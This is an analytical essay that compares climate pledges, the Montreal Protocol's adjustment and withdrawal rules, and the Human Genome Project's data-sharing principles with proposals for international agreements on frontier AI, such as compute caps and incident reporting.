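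It is hard to tell from Climate Action Tracker's estimates whether the pledges changed policy. In 2015 it expected 3.6°C of warming under the policies of the time and 2.7°C if governments kept the pledges they had just made. It now expects 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C under current pledges. Its methods have changed, so the comparison is rough, but policies seem to have caught up with the 2015 pledges, while the pledges themselves have hardly improved. The pledges may have led governments to adopt stronger policies, or governments may have pledged only what they already expected cheaper clean energy to let them do.

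Critics of Paris believe the second explanation. Suppose a country's existing policies will cut its emissions from 100 to 90. It can pledge to reach 92, beat the target and receive praise for compliance, even though the pledge changed nothing. The Nation reports that analysts considered China's 2025 pledge to cut emissions by at least 7 per cent easily achievable, and that Russia and Turkey submitted targets weaker than their existing policies would deliver. When targets are low, a high success rate is almost no evidence of the agreement's effect. Governments that set low targets may still be doing a lot, because some promise cautiously to avoid the embarrassment of missing them.

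States cannot enforce each other's pledges under the Paris Agreement, but its defenders point to its wide membership and its domestic effects. In the clearest example, Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2021 that the government's climate law left too much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030. The court drew on the Paris temperature goal to judge what the constitution required. The ruling helped lead to a stronger law, enforceable within Germany, that raised the 2030 target from a 55 per cent cut in emissions to 65 per cent.

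Defenders also credit the Paris Agreement with reassuring investors. The Straits Times reports that climate finance averaged $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, up 32 per cent on the previous two years, but subsidies and falling prices could explain all of that increase.

The Paris Agreement has probably had some effect, mainly in countries with active courts, voters who care about the climate and industries that stand to gain, but it is unlikely to account for most of the improvement. Climate Action Tracker finds that overall progress has stalled for five years, despite a full round of new pledges and the first stocktake in that time.

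### What experiments show about review

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of review from other changes between climate conferences. In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), Barrett and Dannenberg had groups of players choose a collective target, pledge individual contributions and then decide how much real money to contribute to avoiding a shared loss. In some groups, the players also reviewed one another's conduct. These groups set higher targets and pledged more, but contributed little more, if any.

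This makes sense if pledging is free. A player who expects scrutiny can please the others immediately by promising more, and pays only when contributing. A similar sequence preceded the Antalya conference. The stocktake called for much more, and countries then submitted NDCs that mentioned it but fell short of what it called for. However, defenders of Paris rely on the pressure of voters, courts and reputations, which students who meet once in a laboratory don't face.

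*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) reports survey experiments on national samples of Americans. The experiments asked about compliance with the Paris Agreement and told some respondents, chosen at random, that foreign countries had criticised the United States. Criticism increased support for complying. The increase was largest when the country had done part of what it promised, and smaller when it had done nothing or had complied in full. A government could also weaken the effect by defending its record. Democrats responded more than Republicans, and criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries.

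These results measure opinion, and a government can ignore a modest shift in it, especially among its opponents' voters. The pattern is also a problem for a treaty that relies on shaming countries, because those that do nothing most need persuading.

In *Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement* (2023), Dannenberg and colleagues surveyed hundreds of diplomats and scientists who had taken part in climate negotiations. Respondents judged that shaming has most influence on countries with good political institutions, strong public concern about the climate, and ambitious targets. Governments may also hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures, according to Harvard International Review.

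### AI coordination by pledge

The main AI agreements of the past three years are promises that companies and governments wrote for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a policy stating which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would measure them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the limit it had set.

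This is close to an NDC, since each company chooses its own limit. The signatories were supposed to publish their policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in March 2025. The commitments had no equivalent of the stocktake, so nobody was responsible for assessing whether the policies would be enough if every company followed them.

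The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that, in the American accord of 2026, technology companies meeting President Trump at the White House pledged to monitor their models internally, set up a team to verify the monitoring, bring in outside auditors and give independent board members oversight. An auditor with full access could learn more than reviewers of climate reports, who mainly check the arithmetic. But Trump called the pledges "morally binding", so a company could drop them without breaking a law. The administration has also rejected centralised international control of AI, so the accord is unlikely to lead to a treaty.

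France led a wider declaration in November 2026. Its first signatories included Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian company Cohere, according to Global News. They agreed to work towards a common way of managing risk, to accept responsibility for their part in AI, and to warn one another about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. They also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that people can compare models. This part most resembles the Paris reporting system, and Antalya showed that governments can struggle for years to agree on such formats. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, did not object to the contents but told Global News that voluntary promises without regulators to follow them up had not worked before.

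In 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for humans to keep control of AI, possibly with the help of a global oversight body. The signatories included Germany, South Africa, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China or India. The countries that signed mostly do not build frontier models, so their declaration resembles a call for emission cuts from states with no coal. It may still be useful, because these countries buy AI services and host data centres, and could agree on conditions for both.

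After a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, and they planned a dedicated dialogue for November 2026. Whatever those talks produced, such a channel requires little of either side. Each government wants to know quickly whether an attack on its networks came from the other government or from an AI system that had escaped control, because a mistake could start a conflict. The channel therefore mostly solves a coordination problem and can last without penalties. It does not slow the AI race, and each government would still decide which incidents to mention.

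Voluntary promises can become legal duties. California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives legal force to much of what companies promised in Seoul. A company that had already written its policy had less reason to fight such a law. As in the German climate case, a domestic institution took the binding step. The Indian Express column sees similar value in the eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace that governments agreed on at the UN in 2015. It argues that norms without enforcement still build habits of consultation, but notes that reaching this point took a decade.

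### What an AI version of Paris would measure

Several writers want to replace scattered promises with a single agreement. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes commitments that countries would regularly update, along with common definitions of frontier models, mandatory incident reports, protection against theft and independent testing of dangerous systems. She also wants political bodies that can impose consequences on parties that ignore their commitments. The Paris Agreement has no such bodies, and she takes this part of her plan from nuclear control.

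*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* stays closer to the Paris model. It argues that imposed goals deter countries while complete freedom produces no results, and recommends shared goals with voluntary commitments and peer review. Governments would phase the agreement in, give developing countries technical help and make separate arrangements for different uses of AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) proposes a framework centred on the UN. The report comes from a World Internet Conference programme with many Chinese members, and its approach is close to China's official preference.

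All of these plans need something to pledge. Climate negotiators can convert every greenhouse gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide, a common unit that lets them add up the pledges and estimate the resulting temperature. AI has no such unit, and each of the obvious candidates has a weakness that a country or company could exploit.

| Possible pledge | What reviewers could measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
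| Limit the size of training runs | Computing operations used | Better methods get more from the same computation |
| Test models before release | Which tests took place, and the results | Developers can choose easy tests |
| Report serious incidents | Number of reports and how fast they came | The most honest developer looks the most dangerous |
| Protect models from theft | Results of trial break-ins | Publishing the results helps thieves |
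| Spend more on safety research | Money or computing power | Developers can relabel ordinary work as safety |

Even good measurements would be hard to add together. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.6 per cent. If nine of them keep a pledge to cut their risk to 0.1 per cent, but the tenth takes more risks to get ahead and reaches 10 per cent, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 10.8 per cent. A stocktake would show that nine out of ten parties had cut their risk by nine tenths, even though the overall risk had risen. With emissions, cuts of that size by nine countries would have outweighed a large increase by the tenth.

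The timetable would need to change as well. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing power needed for a given result would fall about 180-fold between two reviews five years apart. A pledge to stay below a fixed amount of computation would therefore allow far more capable systems by the time anyone reviewed it. Reviewing pledges every few months would help, but it might be difficult for diplomats, who have spent more than two weeks negotiating a single climate text.

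Publicity may be enough to sustain promises that the parties mostly have their own reasons to keep, such as using a common format for reporting incidents. It is unlikely to be enough for a promise to delay a powerful model, because criticism does little to deter a company or government that thinks it is about to beat its rivals. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment similarly promised more under review but contributed about the same.

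The Paris Agreement accepted weaker terms to gain wider membership, which mattered because emissions came from nearly two hundred countries. Frontier AI comes mostly from two, the United States and China, so wide membership would help less and weak terms would do more harm. But Kyoto's binding targets never applied to either country, while Paris included both from the start. If neither will accept binding limits on AI, an agreement built on pledges may be the only kind that includes them both. It would then have to focus on pledges that each country would want to keep while competing with the other.

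## Tightening an agreement and leaving it

Governments that sign an agreement on AI will know much more about the technology a few years later, so they will need a way to change the terms. They will also need rules for members that want to leave. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have tightened its limits repeatedly since 1987, and none has left. Under the Paris Agreement, each government decides how far to tighten its own plan, and the United States has left twice.

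### A general treaty first, specific duties later

The Vienna Convention of 1985 is a framework convention. Villalobos and Maas explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that such a treaty states shared aims, sets broad duties, and creates a regular meeting of the parties with a secretariat. Governments add specific duties later in separate treaties called protocols, which are usually open only to members of the convention.

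This method lets governments start work on a problem before they agree on how to solve it. On ozone, they went from the convention to a protocol with binding limits in 30 months, but other subjects have taken much longer. Villalobos and Maas calculate that the Kyoto Protocol came into force 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. The first protocol on biological diversity took ten years.

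The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom they cite, gives a reason to expect such delays. Governments often choose a framework convention because they cannot agree on anything stronger, and they still disagree when talks on a protocol begin. The ozone negotiators had unusual help from news of the Antarctic hole, which arrived two months after they adopted the convention.

### Amendments and adjustments

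The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change it in two ways. One is an amendment, which adds new chemicals or new kinds of duty and binds only the states that ratify it. Other states stay in the protocol under the older rules. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* records, for example, that Pakistan ratified the latest amendment on 22 October 2025 and had to comply from 20 January 2026, 90 days later.

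An adjustment changes the size or timing of cuts in a chemical that the Montreal Protocol already controls. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment if that majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The change takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the parties and binds all of them, including any that voted against it. A government that cannot accept it would have to leave the protocol.

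The parties have always agreed on adjustments without a vote. The voting rule may still have helped, because a government that could lose a vote has more reason to bargain than to block. Adjustments also spare governments from having to ratify again at home, which in the United States would take 67 votes in the Senate.

States rarely give others this much power over them. They probably accepted it because the power is narrow. An adjustment can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical but cannot add a new one. An adjustment can still hurt a country, though. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, which the parties had set by adjustment less than a year after the Soviet Union collapsed.

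### From five CFCs to the Kigali Amendment

The main steps often combined both methods. The dates below are for developed countries, and developing countries had longer.

| Meeting | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | – | Original treaty: halve five CFCs by 1998 and freeze halons |
| London, 1990 | End those CFCs and most uses of halons by 2000 | Add other CFCs and two chlorinated solvents |
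| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs by 1996 and halons by 1994 | Add HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide |
| Montreal, 2007 | End HCFCs about ten years sooner | – |
| Kigali, 2016 | – | Cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036 |

The Kigali Amendment dealt with a problem the protocol had helped to create. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs and HCFCs with HFCs, some of which warm the planet thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Micronesia and Mauritius, two island states, proposed controls on HFCs in 2009. Several governments objected that a treaty about ozone was the wrong place to regulate greenhouse gases, and the parties took seven years to agree.

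The parties reached agreement on HFCs partly by setting different timetables. China and most developing countries have until 2045 to cut HFCs by 80 per cent. India, Iran and several Gulf states, where air conditioning is harder to do without, have until 2047 to cut them by 85 per cent.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/25* (2023) recorded 155 parties to the amendment in October 2023, and its *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) recorded 169 two years later. By mid-November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had joined, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The remaining 22 include Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. At the recent rate of about seven a year, the last would join around the end of 2029. From 2033, members must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not joined, which gives those countries a further reason to ratify.

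The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an official estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The estimate assumes that countries carry it out in full and would otherwise have let HFC use keep growing. Some would have acted anyway, as the European Union had already begun to do, so the amendment itself will probably avoid somewhat less warming.

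### What the tightening achieved

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Levels in the atmosphere are falling slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared.

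The official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research on how space debris and feedstock chemicals could delay its recovery by up to a decade.

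To estimate what the treaty prevented, scientists simulate the atmosphere as if CFC use had kept growing. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) assumed growth of 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, global ozone fell 17 per cent below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67 per cent below it by 2065. Severe ozone loss over the poles lasted all year, and skin-burning ultraviolet light more than doubled during summer in the northern middle latitudes.

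The growth rate makes a large difference. At 3 per cent a year, CFC production would have been about six times its 1988 level by 2050. In Swanson and Mason's economic projection, it would have been 2.3 to 2.8 times that level, and even that was probably too high. The simulation is therefore better evidence of what unlimited CFC use would do than of what governments would have allowed. People would have noticed the damage long before 2065, and many countries would have responded.

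Estimates for shorter periods depend less on such guesses. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield et al., 2015) found that without the treaty the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013, and that a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011.

Protecting the ozone layer also benefits health and the climate. According to a 2024 UN speech in EIN Presswire's *Protecting the ozone layer for people, nature and climate stability*, it will prevent about two million cases of skin cancer each year by 2030. The speech also said that a healthy ozone layer should avoid 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming by the end of the century, because strong ultraviolet light would damage plants, so they would absorb less carbon.

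### Why the large ozone hole of 2026 does not overturn this

NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It covered an average of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, roughly 30 per cent more than the average of about 19 million for the same weeks of 2025.

The weather can explain a change that fast, but chlorine cannot. Chlorine has fallen by a third in 25 years, little more than one percentage point a year, and less chlorine should mean less ozone destruction. The reactions that destroy ozone fastest take place on clouds that form only in extreme cold, and a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps cold air over Antarctica. Large waves rising from the lower atmosphere usually break up the vortex. In August and September 2026 these waves were weak, so the cold area was larger and, as the Ozone Secretariat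 notes, lasted longer than in many recent years.

The hole was also shallower than the worst ones of earlier decades. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole one to two million square miles (about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

A single bad season is a weak test of the treaty, and so is the mild one before it. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang et al., 2025) used a better test, comparing satellite records with simulations by month and altitude. The recovery matched the pattern expected from falling levels of ozone-depleting substances, and natural variation alone was very unlikely to have caused it.

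### Why Paris has no equivalent

The Paris Agreement says that each new national plan "will represent a progression" beyond the last. The International Court of Justice reads this as a legal duty, but no body can reject a weak plan or write a stronger one.

If the Paris Agreement had an adjustment procedure like the Montreal Protocol's, two thirds of the parties could vote to deepen everyone's emission cuts, and the change would take effect six months later. Governments, including those of the largest emitters, would never have signed such an agreement, because other countries' votes could then change how they power their economies. The treaty they adopted in 2015 therefore has no way to force its members to make deeper cuts.

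When the Montreal parties adopt an adjustment, a country that accepts a tighter limit knows that its competitors must meet one too. Under the Paris Agreement, a government that strengthens its plan has to hope that others will follow.

### How states leave, and what happened when one did

By their terms, the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement are about equally easy to leave. A party to the Paris Agreement can give notice three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and its membership ends a year after that notice. Under the ozone treaties, a party must wait four years and then give a year's notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that no party has used the ozone clause and that only the United States has used the Paris one.

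President Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017. Because of the three-year waiting period, the United States could not give notice until 4 November 2019, and it left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was back on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the waiting period had long passed, so only the year's notice remained, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

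That month Trump also ordered the government to leave the underlying 1992 climate convention, which likewise requires a year's notice. This could be harder to reverse, because lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention under the Senate's 1992 approval or would need a new vote. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement.

### Whether an easy exit helps or harms

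A right to leave can persuade a cautious government to join. Suppose it sees an 80 per cent chance of gaining 2 from a treaty and a 20 per cent chance of losing 10. If it could never leave, it would expect to lose 0.4 and would stay out. If it could leave after losing 1, it would expect to gain 1.4 and would join.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied such provisions across many treaties, including in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), written with Allison Nau. Finke cites that paper when discussing withdrawal rights as an incentive to take part. Koremenos's earlier *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) argued that states uncertain about an agreement's effects can start with a limited term and renew it once they have learned more. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed this pattern. It had an initial term of 25 years because some states without nuclear weapons did not want to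 renounce them permanently, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

The right to withdraw can also weaken a treaty after states have joined. A company deciding whether to rebuild a factory that will last 20 years will give little weight to a rule its government could abandon in one year. Other governments will hesitate to make sacrifices that are worthwhile only if everyone stays. A member can also demand weaker terms by threatening to leave, much as the United States insisted on voluntary targets before it joined.

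The American exits partly support both views. The right to leave may have made it easier for the United States to join in 2016, and no other state has followed it in leaving. But its absence removed the second-largest emitter from the national pledges. The two treaties' withdrawal clauses are so similar that their wording cannot explain why Paris lost a member and Montreal did not. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would lose trade and perhaps payments, while the United States lost neither by leaving Paris.

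A state that left an AI agreement might gain an advantage over its rivals, so the incentive to leave could be stronger than under the Montreal Protocol or the Paris Agreement. Negotiators would have to make membership valuable, perhaps through access to chips, because a long notice period would only delay the exit.

### Treaty time and AI time

METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. If the trend held, this is how much would change during the steps of the two environmental treaties:

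| Step | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment takes effect | 6 | 1.7 | 3-fold |
| Notice for leaving either treaty | 12 | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol | 30 | 8.3 | 320-fold |
| One ozone assessment cycle | 48 | 13.3 | 10,000-fold |
| One cycle of Paris plans | 60 | 16.7 | 100,000-fold |

In November 2026, the best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours. At this rate, they would reach about 85 hours, or two working weeks, in six months. In four years they would reach roughly 140 working years, which is too far beyond the data to treat as a forecast. A model that can do tasks twice as long also isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. But even if progress were four times slower, task length would double more than three times during a four-year assessment cycle like the one used for ozone.

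An adjustment takes at least a year from proposal to effect, because a party has to circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it, and the change takes effect six months after that. Scientific advice is also delayed. Under NOAA's timetable for the 2026 ozone assessment, journals had to accept all the cited papers by 1 June, seven months before the finished report was due. With a similar delay, a report on AI would be almost two doublings out of date when it was published.

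An AI treaty could speed this up by letting a technical body change numerical limits within a range set by governments. The European Union already lets its Commission update the computing threshold in the AI Act, unless the Parliament or member governments object within a few months. A treaty could also schedule changes in advance. For example, its limit on training computation could fall every few months to offset better training methods, and the reductions would continue unless the parties voted to stop them.

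The United States and China would probably not let a simple majority bind them. One possible compromise is the Montreal rule, under which an adjustment needs separate majorities of developing and developed countries. An AI agreement could require a majority in each of two groups, one including the United States and the other including China. Either country could then block a change with its allies' help, but a single small state could not.

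### The case for and against a framework convention on AI

Villalobos and Maas argue that a framework convention may be the most practical treaty for AI. They worry that governments will otherwise split into two camps. One would be led by the United States, with model safety rules that preserve the American lead, and the other by China, with more emphasis on sharing the benefits. A convention could commit both camps to general aims and leave specific questions, such as how to test models, to protocols.

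They also point out that governments do not yet know what AI will be able to do or which rules will work. Treaties are hard to amend, so a detailed one written in a hurry could commit governments to bad rules for decades. With a convention, governments could add detail as they learned.

The main objection is delay. The same paper warns that AI's harms may come sooner than those of climate change and be harder to repair, so there may not be time for years of vague duties. Some governments would also treat a minimum standard as all they had to do. The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Villalobos and Maas criticise its exceptions for national security and private companies, and its limited attention to the risks of advanced models.

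They therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention would set specific duties wherever states already agree, including bans on some highly dangerous systems, and would establish a body from the start to check compliance. It would also list the protocols governments must negotiate, set deadlines for them, and reward compliance with access to markets or to AI itself.

A hybrid would fix the main weaknesses of a framework convention if governments accepted it, but many of its proposed features are what make a strong treaty hard to agree on. A deadline cannot force governments to finish negotiating a protocol, as the six-year wait after Copenhagen for a successor to Kyoto showed. The case for a hybrid is strongest for modest duties on which the large powers' positions already overlap, such as reporting dangerous incidents.

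### When to relax a limit on AI

The Montreal Protocol only had to become stricter, because nobody expected CFCs to become safe. Limits on AI might need to loosen if researchers learned to control more powerful systems. Finke reviewed nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found that none specified conditions for ending its restrictions because they had served their purpose.

Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed an agreement capping the computing power used to train a model, and that members have no technical means to halt one another's training. Finke rates possible conditions for raising the cap by how accurately they track the risk, how easily members can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

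| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Ease of verifying | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
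| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress on safety is the most accurate condition, but it is hard to define. Members could ask an expert council to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but governments might not accept its judgement. They could set a narrower test, such as a capable model that skilled attackers cannot trick into giving harmful help, but a model that passed could still be dangerous in other ways. A lack of incidents is easier to check, but a safe record under the cap is weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

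Finke therefore borrows the two stages of the ozone treaties but reverses their order. The Vienna Convention began with research and left restrictions for later. Because AI moves so much faster, Finke would impose the cap immediately and give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing it. These would cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

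A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With a year's notice, as under Paris, the members might have to stay under the cap for eight months after the outsider had caught up. The notice period would have to be shorter if construction became faster, but it could be longer if members could monitor the world's chips and had earlier warning of the outsider's progress. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

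The four-month period protects members from outsiders better than from one another. The United States or China could call almost anything an extraordinary event, and it would already have the data centres it needed. When North Korea invoked a similar clause in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other states disputed its claim, and many members still do not recognise its departure. On METR's trend, the length of task AI can complete would also double within four months, although a cap on training would presumably slow that.

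The fixed term creates another way out. Finke's cap ends after five years unless the parties agree to keep it, whereas the Montreal Protocol's limits stay in force unless its parties agree to change them. A government that wanted to race again could therefore reject every proposed condition until the cap expired, avoiding the embarrassment of withdrawing. Developers who expected the cap to end could also stockpile chips and data beforehand, and Finke accepts that this is a weakness.

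## Joint research and open data in the Human Genome Project

No treaty governed the Human Genome Project, yet laboratories in six countries gave away data that companies would have paid for. People who want governments to build AI together, or to share research on its safety, therefore often cite the project.

### How the project ran

The project began in the United States, where many biologists opposed it. The Department of Energy, whose predecessors had studied the genetic effects of radiation since the 1940s, proposed it in the mid-1980s. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* recounts that the biologist David Baltimore expected the sequencing to take 100 years, and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, at first did not want to take part. Critics feared that one huge project would use up the grants that small laboratories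 depended on. In 1990 the two agencies published a plan that called for about $200 million a year for 15 years and a finished sequence by 2005.

Other countries paid for their own laboratories, but *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing. The laboratories could conveniently divide the work by chromosome, since cells store their DNA in these separate packages. *The International Human Genome Project* (Birney, 2021) notes that Japanese and German teams sequenced chromosome 21 and a French centre sequenced chromosome 14.

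The project's leaders met in Bermuda every year from 1996 to 1998. Each laboratory listed the stretches of DNA it planned to sequence in a shared online index, so that no other laboratory would waste money sequencing them too. This tempted laboratories to claim more than they could handle, so in 1997 the leaders agreed that a laboratory could claim only about three times as much DNA as it had sequenced and released the year before.

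They also agreed that a finished sequence should contain no more than one error in 10,000 letters. Laboratories checked this by swapping raw data and reassembling one another's sequences. They did not need inspectors because a second laboratory could independently determine the correct sequence.

By 1999 five large centres, four in the United States and one in Britain, were doing most of the work, and their leaders often held weekly phone calls.

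Some historians think the idea of a single international project was partly constructed later. For most of the 1990s, "Human Genome Project" usually meant the American programme, the only national one that had aimed from the start to sequence the whole genome. Britain's public programme, launched a year earlier than the American one, paid many groups to study the regions of the genome that interested them, often because of a particular disease. When the leading laboratories published their draft in 2001, they described the whole effort as one international collaboration dating from 1990. Birney disagrees with these historians and says that scientists planned it as an international project from the beginning, partly on principle and partly because it looked too big for one country.

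Scientists planned across borders early on, but the funding supports the historians' view that countries with different aims gradually joined an American and British plan and had to accept its rules. An international AI project might well form in the same way, around whichever country was already paying for most of the work.

### The Bermuda Principles

At the first Bermuda meeting, in February 1996, the laboratories agreed to post every assembled stretch of sequence longer than 1,000 letters on their websites, preferably within a day, even if it still contained errors. They also agreed to send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. The American rule since 1992 had allowed a delay of up to six months.

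John Sulston of the Sanger Centre in England and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St Louis proposed the daily rule. They had worked this way while sequencing a worm's genome, and had found that quick sharing exposed mistakes and stopped laboratories from duplicating work. Sharing human DNA sequences quickly also made it harder to patent a gene without knowing what it did, because an inventor can't patent something that is already public.

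The delegates approved the principles by a show of hands, but few could commit their governments. Funders enforced rapid release through their grants. The Wellcome Trust made it a condition of funding in 1996, and NIH did the same that April. NIH could not forbid patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets American universities and small firms patent what they discover with public money. It said that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting and that it would monitor its grantees. Laboratories also put pressure on one another. Waterston recalled that unreleased data "didn't count" towards the final sequence.

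Some of the resistance was scientific. Maynard Olson, a leading gene mapper who supported open access, thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check whether its machine was working properly. Craig Venter, who later led the rival private effort, also objected to imposing nightly release on every laboratory.

Commercial objections were stronger outside the United States. An American inventor could apply for a patent up to a year after publication, but in Europe publication ruled out a patent immediately. The German research ministry allowed its laboratories to keep data confidential for up to six months, and had promised eight companies private access for three months after that. In March 1997 the heads of the two American genome programmes warned the ministry that a country with such a policy was not really taking part in the project. A leading German scientist, André Rosenthal,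 threatened to turn down a grant of about $12 million unless he could publish immediately. By the 1998 meeting, the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from the policy.

Japan's funding agency held finished sequences for review, which could delay their release by several months. In 1998 American and British funders wrote to Ken-ichi Matsubara, a leading Japanese genome scientist, to complain about the delays. The agency later let its scientists comply with the principles under an unwritten understanding. China joined the project in 1999 on condition that it accepted the principles.

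Laboratories often missed the 24-hour target. The Sanger Centre itself was releasing data weekly a month before the first Bermuda meeting, and in 1997 some centres released it only quarterly. Maxson Jones and colleagues call the daily standard partly aspirational and think sharing before publication mattered much more than the exact deadline.

Funders can evidently make laboratories share data, but the project is weaker evidence that governments can make one another do so. NIH and the Wellcome Trust were paying for nine tenths of the sequencing and could probably have finished without Germany or Japan, so exclusion was a credible threat. An AI consortium would have much less power over a member whose chips or engineers it could not replace.

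### The contest with Celera

The company that Venter and Perkin-Elmer announced in May 1998 became Celera Genomics. The public laboratories first mapped the positions of large pieces of DNA, then broke up and sequenced each piece. Celera skipped the mapping, broke up the whole genome at once and relied on computers to reassemble it. This was quicker and cheaper, but the human genome contains many nearly identical passages, so the software could leave gaps or misplace fragments.

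Celera promised to release its data every three months, while selling subscriptions to its database and patenting selected genes. In June 1998 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked whether taxpayers still needed to fund a project that a company might finish first. Francis Collins, who led the NIH programme, replied that Celera's promise was not binding and the company's owners could change their minds. He contrasted this promise with the public project's rule of releasing data daily. Scientists had been divided over that rule two years earlier, but it became one of the best arguments for keeping the public project.

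The public project also sped up. The Wellcome Trust committed more money, and the laboratories bought the same new sequencing machines as Celera. The project moved its deadline for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 and decided to produce a rough draft by 2001. The draft covered about 94 per cent of the genome, with many gaps. Issues in Science and Technology credits the competition with producing a better draft sooner than either side could have alone.

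Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy negotiated a joint announcement by the public project and Celera. President Clinton announced both drafts at the White House on 26 June 2000, with Tony Blair joining from London. In February 2001 the public project published its paper in *Nature* and Celera published in *Science*. Celera had used the public data in its own assembly, but it never made the quarterly releases, and most users who wanted more than a million letters of its sequence had to pay for a subscription.

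The Bermuda Principles therefore helped Celera, a competitor that did not follow them. The public project could tolerate this because it wanted the sequence to be used, and Celera's use of the data took nothing away from anyone else. A government that published its best methods for training AI would also help its rivals, and might be much less willing to accept that.

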